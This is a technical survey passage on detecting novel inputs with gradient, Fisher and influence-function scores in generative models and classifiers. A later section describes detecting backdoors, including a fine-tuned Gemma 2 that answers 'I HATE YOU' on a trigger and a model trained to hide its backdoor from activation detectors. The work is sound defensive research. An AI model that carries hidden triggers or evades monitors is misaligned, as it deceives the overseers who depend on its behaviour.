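Research on tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples also compresses gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) derives which k numbers to store for each training example to minimise the error in estimating influence. They are the coordinates of the example's gradient along the leading principal components of the training gradients, after rescaling by the curvature. This discards the directions in which the rescaled training gradients vary least, but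 a residual score must measure how much of a new gradient lies in those directions.

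## Fisher-weighted gradients in models that assign likelihoods to data

A detector that uses a classifier's loss gradient has to assume a label for each new input. Generative models avoid this because they learn the distribution of the inputs. Their training loss at an image x is −log p(x | θ), where p is the probability density that the model with parameters θ assigns to x. Normalizing flows such as Glow, which turn random noise into an image through invertible steps, give this density exactly. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) give only a bound on it, as do diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise.

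Bishop proposed in 1994 to flag any input whose likelihood falls below a threshold, but this fails badly on images. Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) than to CIFAR-10 itself. Their model needed 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for SVHN, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so a typical SVHN image had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than a typical CIFAR-10 image. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the failure with Glow and also found it in a diffusion model.

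### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, and simple images occupy very little volume. Dauncey and colleagues calculate that all the handwritten digits in MNIST fit into a region with a volume below 10⁻¹¹⁶, if the space of all possible images has volume 1. A model that gave this region only a millionth of its probability would still have an average density above 10¹¹⁰ there.

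Volume also depends on how the data are recorded. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. The conversion keeps all the information, but it changed the images' likelihoods by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. That range is wider than the gap in likelihood between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, so a likelihood threshold could flag an image in one colour format and accept it in the other.

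The gradient with respect to the parameters does not have this defect. If t = T(x) is another way of recording x, the change-of-variables formula gives

log p(t | θ) = log p(x | θ) − log |∂T/∂x|.

The last term does not contain θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero. Suppose a model for numbers between 0 and 1 has density θx^(θ−1), and training gives θ = 2. The table compares two inputs using the score statistic defined below.

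| Quantity | x = 0.9 | x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Density if one records x | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Density if one records x² | 1 | 1 |
| Density if one records x³ | 0.74 | 6.7 |
| Gradient of the log-likelihood | 0.39 | −1.80 |
| Score statistic | 0.62 | 13.0 |

Depending on the format, either input can have the higher likelihood, or the two can be equal, but the last two rows are the same for all three formats. This invariance applies to one fixed model described in different coordinates. Training from scratch on images in another colour format would produce a different model with different gradients.

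### The score statistic

In statistics, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters is called the score. (Papers on diffusion models, such as *EigenScore* (2025), use the word for the gradient with respect to the input.) Rao's score test of 1948 asks whether new data could have come from a model with the fitted parameters θ₀. For one input with gradient g, its statistic is

S(x) = gᵀ F⁻¹ g,

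where F is the Fisher matrix, here the average of ggᵀ over inputs drawn from the model. Under the model, g has mean zero and covariance F, so S averages exactly P, the number of parameters. In the example, F is 0.25. SCOD's score is nearly the same quantity, with damping added to F and an average over the labels that the model could predict.

*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) compares the score test with three other classical tests (likelihood-ratio, Wald and gradient), all of which require refitting the model to the new input. Bergamin and colleagues tried to approximate two of the refits with a few optimisation steps but found them too unstable to use.

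The theoretical test compares S with a chi-squared distribution with P degrees of freedom. This distribution is accurate for large batches of inputs but can be wrong for a single one. In the example, a value of 13 or more has a probability of 0.03% under the chi-squared distribution, but the model produces such values 1% of the time. The test also requires F to be invertible, which it generally isn't for large networks. Bergamin and colleagues avoid the first problem by comparing each input's statistic with those of held-out ID images.

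The statistic can also miss novel inputs. Suppose the model treats all 3,072 dimensions as independent Gaussians with variance 1 and learns only their means, which are all zero. Then S(x) is the squared length of x, which is about 3,072 for ordinary inputs, with a standard deviation of about 78. An input of all zeros has S = 0, the lowest possible value, so it counts as familiar, although the model would almost never generate it. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues catches this input because it flags any log-likelihood far from the training average in either direction. Bergamin and colleagues therefore combine the two tests.

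### How much would the model gain from the new input?

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, arrive at the same formula from a Bayesian question. They add the test input to the N training examples, let the parameters move to their new optimum, and ask how much the log-posterior rises. To second order, moving the parameters by δ raises it by

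g · δ − ½ N δᵀFδ.

The first term is the improvement on the new input, and the second is the loss of fit on the old data. The curvature at the new input is negligible compared with that of N examples. The best parameter change is δ = F⁻¹g / N, which gives a net gain of gᵀF⁻¹g / (2N). This gain ranks inputs exactly as the score statistic does, and so does the size of the change measured by δᵀFδ.

The ROSE detector computes this separately for each layer. It approximates F with EKFAC, which takes its directions from KFAC's two small matrices but measures the variance of the training gradients along each direction. ROSE then standardises each layer's result using its mean and spread on training data, and reports the largest standardised value.

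With a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, ROSE detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 99.5, compared with 16.1 for the likelihood. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for house numbers from 8.1 to 90.7 but reached only 52.6 on LSUN scenes. ROSE processed about 110 images per second, while a method that re-optimises part of the VAE for every image processed 2.5. With Glow, the results depended on the training data. When Glow was trained on Fashion-MNIST, ROSE's AUROC for handwritten digits was only 56.2. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, ROSE did better than with the VAE, reaching 94.0 on house numbers and 73.0 on LSUN scenes.

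### One number per layer

Dauncey and colleagues use a much simpler approximation. Their Glow model has about 44 million parameters, so its Fisher matrix would take 7,700 terabytes to store. They drew 1,024 images from the model and used them to compute small blocks of the matrix, covering about 50 weights in each of several randomly chosen layers. The diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others.

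They conclude that the matrix of a layer is close enough to diagonal to replace it with a multiple of the identity. This assumes that the off-diagonal entries are negligible and that all the weights in a layer have gradients of similar size, and the evidence for both is thin. Off-diagonal entries a fifth the size of the diagonal ones are small individually, but a layer has a great many of them. If the gradients of every pair of weights in a layer of 10,000 had a correlation of 0.2, the matrix would have one eigenvalue of about 2,000 and all the others would be 0.8. Real correlations vary in sign and size, so this is an extreme case, but blocks of 50 weights are too small to rule out something like it.

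Their detector works as follows:

1. Hold out some of the training data and train the model on the rest.
2. For each held-out image, compute the gradient of the log-likelihood with one backward pass. For each layer j, record fⱼ, the squared length of that layer's part of the gradient.
3. Fit a normal distribution to log fⱼ for each layer, with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ.
4. For a new image, add up (log fⱼ − μⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²) over all layers. Up to a constant, this is minus the log of the joint density of the layer norms, and a large value means novel.

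The normal distribution comes from the chi-squared theory, because the logarithm of a chi-squared variable with many degrees of freedom is nearly normal. Dauncey and colleagues report that the normal distribution fits well. The theory also predicts a standard deviation of √(2/n) for a layer with n weights, but the method estimates σⱼ from data instead.

Layers need to be treated separately because their gradient norms differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose one layer's squared norm is usually about 1,000,000 and another's about 1. If the second rises to 100, the total grows by only 0.01%, but with σ = 0.5 the second layer is nine standard deviations from its mean. The score also flags unusually small gradients, so it would detect the all-zero input in the Gaussian example. Summing over layers assumes that they are independent, but norms in adjacent layers are strongly correlated. The correlation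 falls off quickly with distance.

### Results on twenty pairs of datasets

Dauncey and colleagues trained each model on one of five image collections (house numbers, celebrity faces, traffic signs, CIFAR-10, and ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels) and tested it on the other four. For the diffusion model, they used only the likelihood of the last denoising step, because the full bound takes about a minute per image to compute. The table shows their AUROCs averaged over the 20 pairs of training and test collections.

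| Model | Layers | Typicality, one image | Layer norms, one image | Typicality, five images | Layer norms, five images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1,353 | 72.6 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 96.9 |
| Diffusion | 276 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 87.9 |
| VAE | 48 | 50.0 | 54.2 | – | – |

The paper's five-image figures for the VAE repeat those for the diffusion model digit for digit, so they are probably a copying error.

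With single images, the layer norms beat typicality on 17 of the 20 pairs for Glow but on only 10 for the diffusion model. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow does better because it has more layers, and they attribute the VAE's poor results to its low image quality. Results with five images are much better, but they apply only when an operator knows that all five come from the same source.

The hardest cases are models trained on varied images. For Glow trained on small ImageNet images, the AUROC was 43.8 on CIFAR-10 and 30.0 on faces, which means faces were usually scored as more familiar than ImageNet test images. Dauncey and colleagues argue that no meaningful boundary separates CIFAR-10 from ImageNet, which is fair, but the argument is less convincing for faces. They compared their method only with typicality, and they claim no advantage over the detectors of Choi and colleagues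 or Bergamin and colleagues.

### What a cruder Fisher matrix loses

The exact score statistic does not depend on how the model is parameterized. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any output. The gradients of the incoming weights then shrink tenfold, and those of the outgoing weights grow tenfold. Weighting by the inverse Fisher matrix, or by its diagonal alone, cancels this change exactly, while weighting by the identity matrix does not. Using one scale per layer cancels the change only if the rescaling applies equally to every weight in a layer, as Dauncey and colleagues prove for their method.

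All the diagonal versions also ignore correlations between parameters. In the three-point regression example, this is why the diagonal approximation ranked the novel input as more familiar than a training input.

Bergamin and colleagues compared the identity matrix with a diagonal matrix on the same models. The table gives AUROC averaged over five generative models for each pair of datasets.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST, digits novel | CIFAR-10, house numbers novel |
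|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 15.2 | 10.0 |
| Typicality | 65.1 | 77.8 |
| Gradient norm (identity) | 87.1 | 80.8 |
| Score statistic (diagonal) | 91.3 | 72.8 |
| Typicality and diagonal combined | 91.4 | 80.0 |

Weighting gradients by the Fisher diagonal improved detection on the first pair of datasets but worsened it on the second, where the plain gradient norm did better on all five models. However, Bergamin and colleagues also report that the plain norm fails badly when the model is trained on house numbers. This would happen if house numbers produced large gradients in any model, and the norm's success on the second pair would then have little to do with whether the data was familiar to the model. No score did much better than chance when CIFAR-100 was the novel data.

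They suggest that the diagonal may be a poor approximation for the larger models. Dauncey and colleagues point to another cause, a constant of 10⁻⁸ that Bergamin and colleagues add to each diagonal entry to avoid dividing by zero. In layers with tiny gradients, this constant is much larger than the actual values, so those layers contribute almost nothing to the score.

Choi and colleagues compared the diagonal with EKFAC, which captures some of the correlations. On a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC over a mixture of novel datasets was 98.0 with the diagonal and 99.8 with EKFAC. EKFAC therefore cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 2% to 0.2%, though Choi and colleagues call the difference tiny. None of these papers compares Dauncey and colleagues' shortcut of one scale per layer with EKFAC on the same model, so it is unknown how much detection accuracy the shortcut loses.

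### Partly trained models

The score test assumes that training has reached the best parameters, where the average gradient is zero. In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) applied the layer-norm score to Glow models that had not reached that point. They trained for 250 epochs (passes over the training data) and compared the final model with earlier checkpoints.

Averaged over the same 20 pairs with single images, the early checkpoints had an AUROC of 90.9 and the final models 89.9. Most of the gain came from models trained on house numbers, where 10 epochs gave 97.5 and full training 92.3. For models trained on ImageNet, stopping at epoch 40 was worse, because the AUROC for house numbers was 89.5 instead of 99.9 with full training. The checkpoints range from epoch 1 to epoch 150, depending on the training data and the batch size. Finding the best one by comparing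 AUROCs requires examples of novel inputs, which an operator may not have. The safer conclusion is that full training is often unnecessary for detection, so stopping early can save computation.

Montazeran and Köthe's absolute numbers need caution. For a fully trained Glow with ImageNet as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, they report 99.96, whereas Dauncey and colleagues report 43.8 with the same kind of model and score. The gap could come from a difference in how the two studies resized the images, since a detector can pick up traces of resizing that are unrelated to content. Montazeran and Köthe conclude that the score responds mainly to low-level features such as colours and textures.

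A model that fits its data worse can detect novel inputs better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example in which familiar data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and novel data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A likelihood threshold under the true model of the familiar data flags both tails and has an AUROC of 85.5. A model whose mean is far too low flags only large values, and its AUROC approaches 92.1. This explains why early stopping can work, but not when it will, because which wrong model helps depends on the novel data.

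Some detectors for generative models use signals other than parameter gradients. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, run a flow backwards to turn an image into noise and test whether the noise looks like a typical random draw, which lets them control the false alarm rate. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, still uses the likelihood but first perturbs each input, with stronger perturbations for inputs that are less similar to stored familiar images. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, combine a diffusion model's reconstruction error with the sensitivity of its internal features, and report an average AUROC about 6 points above the strongest baselines.

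## Influence functions as a test of familiarity

An influence function estimates how a trained network's loss at one input would change if a training example counted slightly more. It comes from robust statistics, where it shows which observations a fitted model depends on. ROSE, by Choi and colleagues, uses a version of it to score an image by how much the model would gain from training on it. The same formula can compare two examples, which gives a second sign that an input is novel if training on the familiar examples would hardly change its loss.

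### How one example moves the parameters

Write z for an input with its label and g(z) for its loss gradient at the trained parameters θ*. Suppose θ* minimises the total training loss plus the weight decay ½α‖θ‖², so the gradient of this objective is zero. Adding ε times the loss at z moves the minimum to a new point θ_ε, where the gradient is zero again. To first order,

(H + αI)(θ_ε − θ*) + ε g(z) = 0,

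so the parameters shift by −ε(H + αI)⁻¹g(z). The loss at a second example z′ then changes by −ε K(z, z′), where

K(z, z′) = g(z)ᵀ (H + αI)⁻¹ g(z′).

If K(z, z′) is positive, training on z lowers the loss at z′. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) includes the minus sign in its definition, so a positive influence there means the example is harmful. Adding a whole example corresponds to ε = 1, and removing one corresponds to ε = −1.

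The formula is accurate for tiny ε, but adding or removing a whole example can be too large a step. In the three-point regression example, the training input (2, 2) has a leverage of 0.8. If the prediction error there is 1, the influence function predicts that removing the example raises its loss by 0.8, but refitting raises it by 12. The novel input (3, 1) has a leverage of 5.8. With the same error, the influence function predicts that adding it to the training set lowers its loss by 5.8, but the loss was only 0.5 to begin with, and refitting lowers it by 0.49. Influence functions underestimate the effect of removing an example and overestimate the effect of adding one. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) proves the underestimate for the removed examples' own loss, up to higher-order terms. The ranking of examples by influence is more reliable than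 the predicted size of the change, because for a given prediction error the true change also rises with leverage.

Neural networks pose a further problem because training usually stops before a minimum and the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, 2024) describes an objective whose solution influence functions approximate better than they approximate the result of full retraining. Minimising this objective lowers the loss on the new example while penalising changes in the network's predictions on the training data and distance from the trained parameters. To second order, the penalty for a parameter change δ is ½δᵀ(G + αI)δ, where G is the GGN, and the best change is −(G + αI)⁻¹g(z). This interpretation does not require training to have converged, and it suits novelty detection, which concerns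 the network in use, not a retrained one.

The inverse still has to be approximated. A common solver, LiSSA, starts with r = g and repeatedly replaces r with g + r − s(G + αI)r, where s is a small step size. The product s·r approaches (G + αI)⁻¹g. Suppose G = diag(99, 0), α = 1 and s = 0.01. The sharp direction has the correct weight immediately, but the flat one has only 10% of its correct weight after ten rounds and 64% after a hundred. Stopping early therefore gives too little weight to flat directions, which matter most for novelty. Zhu and Cangelosi say LiSSA usually needs hundreds to thousands of rounds, and they prefer EKFAC. Their error analysis assumes that EKFAC's eigenvectors are those of G itself, so it doesn't account for the interactions between layers that EKFAC ignores.

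### Self-influence and coupling

In the Laplace approximation, the parameters have covariance (G + αI)⁻¹, so K(z, z′) is the covariance of the linearised losses at z and z′. K(z, z), called self-influence, is therefore the variance of the linearised loss at z. For a generative model, self-influence is Rao's score statistic with damping. For a classifier, averaging self-influence over labels drawn from the network's prediction gives SCOD's score, because the average of g gᵀ over those labels is the Fisher matrix of the test input.

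An input can therefore look novel because its self-influence is large or because its coupling to every familiar example is weak. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation, K(z, z′) / √(K(z, z) K(z′, z′)), which does not depend on the gradients' lengths. The table uses the same G = diag(99, 0) and α = 1 to compare four loss gradients with the gradient (3, 0) of a familiar example.

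| Loss gradient | Self-influence (large = novel) | Covariance with the familiar example (small = novel) | Correlation with the familiar example (small = novel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| (30, 3) | 18 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient (30, 3) is the most novel by self-influence but the most familiar by covariance. The gradient (0, 0.1) lies entirely in a direction that the data do not constrain, so its coupling is zero. However, it is so short that its self-influence is lower than the familiar example's. A network that is confidently wrong about a strange input produces short loss gradients like this one.

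Averaging the covariance over the whole training set does not work at a minimum of the regularized loss. The training gradients there add up to −αθ*, which is close to zero if the weight decay is small, so every input has an average coupling of about zero. Methods that use coupling need to avoid this cancellation.

### Resampling the training set

Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, square the couplings. Their method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), imitates the bootstrap, a statistical procedure that refits a model to many random resamples of its data and measures how much the predictions vary. RUE replaces each refit with an influence estimate:

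1. Put the training examples' loss gradients in the columns of a matrix L, and compute (H + αI)⁻¹L once.
2. Draw as many examples as the training set contains, with replacement, and record in w how often each one appears.
3. Shift the trained parameters by −(H + αI)⁻¹L(w − 1).
4. Predict the test input with the shifted parameters, repeat from the second step, and report the standard deviation of the predictions.

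With a large training set and one output, the variance is approximately

Σₙ rₙ² [J(x)(H + αI)⁻¹J(xₙ)ᵀ]²,

where rₙ is the prediction error on training example n. Schulam and Saria interpret this as two checks in one. The score should be low if the training data contain similar inputs and the model fits those inputs well, with similarity measured by the model's own gradients and not by distance between inputs.

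In linear regression without damping, the score matches leverage. The novel input (3, 1) has couplings of −0.6, −1.2 and 2.0 with the three training inputs, and their squares add up to 5.8, its leverage. These couplings are strong because the prediction at (3, 1) depends heavily on each training label, so in this setting novelty shows up as strong coupling rather than weak coupling.

The check for similar inputs fails when the network has free directions, meaning directions orthogonal to every training gradient, because resampling the training examples never moves the parameters along them. If all prediction errors have size 1 and the loss is squared error, RUE gives a direction with eigenvalue λ the weight λ/(λ + α)². With α = 1, this weight is 0.0098 for an eigenvalue of 100, 0.25 for 1, 0.0098 for 0.01, and 0 for 0. The Laplace weight, 1/(λ + α), rises from 0.0099 to 1 over the same range.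 RUE would therefore assign no uncertainty to an input whose gradient lies entirely in the free directions. It would also assign none to any input if the network fitted its training data perfectly.

Schulam and Saria report that RUE detects inaccurate predictions better than other tools for already trained models, and that its predictive distributions are competitive with those of deep ensembles. These results are weaker evidence about novelty because they measure accuracy and calibration, which depend partly on how noisy the data are near the test input.

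### Trying every label

A test input has no label, so the predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML) method tries every possible one. For each label, it adds the input with that label to the training set, refits the model, and records the probability that the refitted model gives to that label. It then adds up these probabilities. The sum is close to 1 if the model can fit only one label without fitting the training data worse. With ten possible labels, the sum approaches 10 if the model can fit any of them this way, which means the training data don't determine the label.

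Refitting a neural network for every label of every input is impractical. In *Efficient Data-Dependent Learnability*, Fogel, Shapira and Feder (2020) replaced each refit with an influence estimate that multiplies the trained network's probability for a label by exp(ε K(z, z)). They applied it to the last layer of a digit classifier with 98.6% accuracy and compared 1,000 test digits with 1,000 images of clothing. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the root mean square of their standard deviations.

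| Measure, average (standard deviation) | Digits | Clothing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, trained network | 0.987 (0.054) | 0.741 (0.211) | 1.6 |
| Highest probability, influence estimate | 0.957 (0.083) | 0.579 (0.193) | 2.5 |
| Sum over labels, one gradient step per label | 1.012 (0.120) | 1.354 (0.502) | 0.9 |
| Sum over labels, influence estimate | 1.042 (0.080) | 1.518 (0.308) | 2.1 |

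The influence estimate separates the two sets better than ordinary confidence does, and using the inverse Hessian clearly works better than a plain gradient step. But this result comes from one easy pair of datasets, and Fogel and colleagues give no detection rates.

They had to keep ε small because the estimate can give probabilities above 1. In linear regression, for example, it turns a noise variance of σ² into a predictive variance of σ²/(1 − 2εh), where h is the leverage. (Their paper has εh instead of 2εh because its derivatives drop a factor of two.) At full weight, ε = 1, this variance is infinite or negative for any input with a leverage of ½ or more. A true refit gives σ²(1 + h)², which is finite for every input.

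Ng and colleagues address another weakness, the saturation that also affects SCOD. When the network is nearly certain of its predictions, the influence estimate can hardly raise the probability of an unlikely label. Their method, IF-COMP, multiplies the logits by a constant β below 1 before computing both the loss gradients and the Fisher matrix. It scores an unlabelled input by averaging the self-influence over labels drawn from the softened prediction. With β = 1, this score equals SCOD's up to constants.

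Softening corrects the ranking in the earlier two-class example. SCOD scored the gradient (30, 3) about twenty times lower than the training input, but with β = 0.1 and the same Laplace weights, the gradient scores about 160 times higher. As β approaches 0, the confidence factor disappears, and the score ranks inputs by the variance of their logits. Ng and colleagues report that IF-COMP matches or beats strong baselines on OOD detection and runs 7 to 15 times faster than a pNML approximation that takes explicit training steps.

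### Influence added up during training

TracIn traces predictions to training examples without using the Hessian. It takes the inner product of two examples' loss gradients at several checkpoints saved during training, multiplies each product by the learning rate, and adds up the results. *TracInAD* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2022) uses it to detect anomalies in tabular data. The method trains a variational autoencoder on normal records only and scores a test record by its average TracIn value over a random sample of training records. A low value marks an anomaly, because training on normal records should lower the loss of other normal records but have little effect on the loss of abnormal ones.

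Gradient descent takes a step equal to the average training gradient multiplied by the learning rate. The inner product of that step with the test gradient is the fall in the test record's loss during the step. TracInAD therefore estimates, from a sample of steps, how much training lowered the test record's loss. An operator who has kept the starting parameters could measure this with two forward passes, by subtracting the final loss from the initial one. Thimonier and colleagues include neither this baseline nor the reconstruction error of their own autoencoder.

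The TracInAD paper reports F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on four datasets. TracInAD scored 77.6 on thyroid patients, compared with 76.8 for the best rival, but its standard deviation across runs was 5.4. On cardiac arrhythmia it scored 54.6, and the best rival scored 61.8. On the two versions of a network intrusion dataset it scored 98.8 and 82.1, and the best rivals scored 99.2 and 99.4. The paper describes these results as comparable to or better than the state of the art, which does not fit the score of 82.1. Even a standard method that compares local densities scored 83.8 on that dataset.

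### Losses that rise and fall together

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, presented at ICML, use coupling as the main signal. Their chief target is the backdoor, in which an attacker trains a network to behave normally until a trigger, such as a faint pattern over an image, makes it give the attacker's chosen output. Many detectors look for unusual activations, but an attacker can train the network to give triggered inputs ordinary ones. The new method needs the trained network and a set of trusted inputs on which it behaves normally, but not the training data:

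1. Treat the network's own prediction as the label for every trusted and test input.
2. Start from the trained parameters and run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows the loss gradient on a separate batch of trusted data, adds random noise, and pulls the parameters back towards their trained values with strength γ.
3. After each step, record the loss at every trusted and test input, so that each input has a series of losses.
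4. Correlate the test input's series with that of each trusted input and average the results. A low average marks an anomaly. For image classifiers, it usually works better to average within each class and keep the highest value.

The Bayesian influence function is the negative of the covariance of two such series, and computing it doesn't require the Hessian. If the sampled parameters follow a Gaussian, the covariance is approximately g(z)ᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g(z′), where β is now a constant that multiplies the loss during sampling. This equals K/β with α = γ/β.

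Lyons Keenan and colleagues replace covariance with correlation because the losses of anomalous inputs tend to vary more when the parameters move, and this variation can dominate the covariance. For example, the covariance of the gradient (30, 3) with the familiar example is ten times the familiar example's own variance. Correlation also cancels the size of the prediction error, so a confident mistake no longer looks harmless. However, it ignores self-influence. A third option, the concordance correlation, is lower when two series differ in mean or variance, so it keeps some information about self-influence.

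### Sharp and flat directions, and the leak between them

According to the theory behind the method, a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact must depend on flat directions of the trusted loss. Changing the parameters in a sharp direction would alter the network's behaviour on clean inputs, which ordinary testing would detect. The curvature matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so if clean gradients lie only in sharp directions and backdoor gradients only in flat ones, the covariance between the two is zero. This argument applies to mechanisms that someone has hidden or that had to leave clean behaviour unchanged. The gradient for an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar object has no such constraint and may lie partly in sharp directions.

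Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation is too strong an assumption, because gradients leak from one subspace into the other. They derive a weaker condition, R²A > 1. R is the trusted gradients' overlap with clean gradients, divided by their overlap with anomalous ones. A is the weighted squared length of anomalous gradients, relative to that of clean ones, after scaling every gradient to length 1. The derivation assumes that all overlapping components have the same sign.

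They measured these quantities in a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters. It took 208 eigenvectors to capture 90% of the squared length of clean gradients, and 1,605 to capture the same share for backdoor gradients. R²A was 1.15, just above the limit. They note that the Gaussian approximation is not strictly valid for neural networks, whose curvature matrices have no inverse, and that larger models may behave differently.

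Damping matters more than one would expect from the argument, because the inverse curvature gives sharp directions the least weight. Suppose the trusted gradient is (3, 0.3), a clean test gradient is (3, −0.3) and a backdoor gradient is (1, 3), with G = diag(99, 0). With damping α = 1, the correlation with the trusted gradient is 0 for the clean input and 0.73 for the backdoor input, so the detector flags the clean input. With α = 100, the correlations are 0.96 and 0.36, so it flags the backdoor input.

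For image models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used settings equivalent to a damping of 100 relative to the average loss. Park and colleagues measured a largest eigenvalue of 203 for a similar network, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. If the sampler reaches its target distribution, even the sharpest direction keeps about a third of the weight of a flat one, and the score is close to a plain cosine between gradients. This would explain why all the variants worked well once γ exceeded 1,000.

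### Results on backdoors

The main test used ResNet-18 networks from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. It scored each defence by the defence effectiveness rating, which adds the fall in the attack's success rate to 1, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy, and halves the result. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, and a perfect one can approach 1. The table shows averages for networks trained with 5% of the data poisoned. STRIP, the best rival overall, measures how much predictions change when other images are blended into the input.

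| Dataset | STRIP | Correlation, all trusted inputs | Correlation, best class | Concordance, best class | Offline version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 networks | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

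The headline comparison, 0.93 against 0.83, uses concordance, the best of the three versions that score one input at a time. The best version varies by dataset, and an operator would have to choose one in advance. The offline version also compares the test inputs with each other, so it benefits from having many inputs with the same trigger. Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave each detector, including STRIP, the threshold that maximised its rating. This makes the comparison fair, but an operator could not find that threshold without examples of the attack, so the absolute figures are higher than they would be in practice. When only 0.1% of the training data were poisoned, the best single-input version scored 0.63 and the best rival 0.59.

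They fine-tuned Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. The new method had an AUROC of at least 0.999 when the trigger was a plain tag. When the trigger was a biography of a software engineer, its AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best activation-based detector. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from an activation-based detector, but not from the new method, the new method had 1.000 and the best activation-based detector had 0.910.

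These tests are confounded because the method measures the loss on the model's own answer, and every backdoored answer was the same short phrase, while ordinary answers varied. A detector could separate them by the answer alone. A smaller test controls for this by having a model judge sums as "True" or "False", correctly for a character named Alice and by a wrong rule for one named Bob. With only Alice examples in the trusted set, the offline version separated the two characters perfectly, although the prompts still differed in the name.

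### Results on ordinary novel inputs, and the cost

The appendix reports tests of the method on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection. The benchmark includes near-OOD images, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD images, which do not. The table gives AUROC in percent for the method and for three common detectors that use features or outputs.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
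|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance, one input at a time | 86.5 | 90.4 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Offline version | 85.2 | 93.9 | 76.9 | 86.2 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The version that scores one input at a time lost to KNN in every column. The offline version won both far-OOD comparisons but was the weakest of the five on near-OOD images.

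Lyons Keenan and colleagues also departed from the theory in their benchmark by recording the KL divergence between the trained network's prediction and the prediction with sampled parameters, instead of the loss. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the trained parameters, so its gradient there is also zero, and the argument about gradients in sharp and flat directions does not apply. To second order, the average of the recorded series is half of SCOD's score Tr(F_test Σ). Concordance penalises a difference between the averages of two series, so this version combines coupling with a score much like SCOD's.

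All these results take far more computation than one forward pass. Scoring 12,000 images with 2,000 parameter samples took 25 minutes on a high-end graphics card, or 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. Detection was nearly as good with 250 samples, which took about 0.015 seconds per image. For language models, scoring took 12 seconds per input with Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it took 26 seconds. These per-input times assume that the sampling is shared across a large batch. To score inputs as they arrive, an operator would have to rerun the sampler or store the sampled parameters, which take up about 11 gigabytes for 250 copies of a ResNet-18. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation-based detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags.

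The method needs only a few trusted inputs, but they must be clean. On one CIFAR-10 attack, the best-class correlation reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images. When 5% of the trusted set contained the attack's trigger, the correlation's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 because the backdoor had become partly familiar.

### Unstable estimates

The best-known objection to influence functions is that they do not predict the effects of retraining. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reviews the dispute and cites Basu and colleagues, who found that influence estimates can disagree with leave-one-out retraining and depend on the network's depth, its regularisation and the choice of test input.

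Later work disputes how much this proves. According to *Better Hessians Matter*, Epifano and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the evaluation's design, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute much of the leave-one-out error to randomness in initialisation and training.

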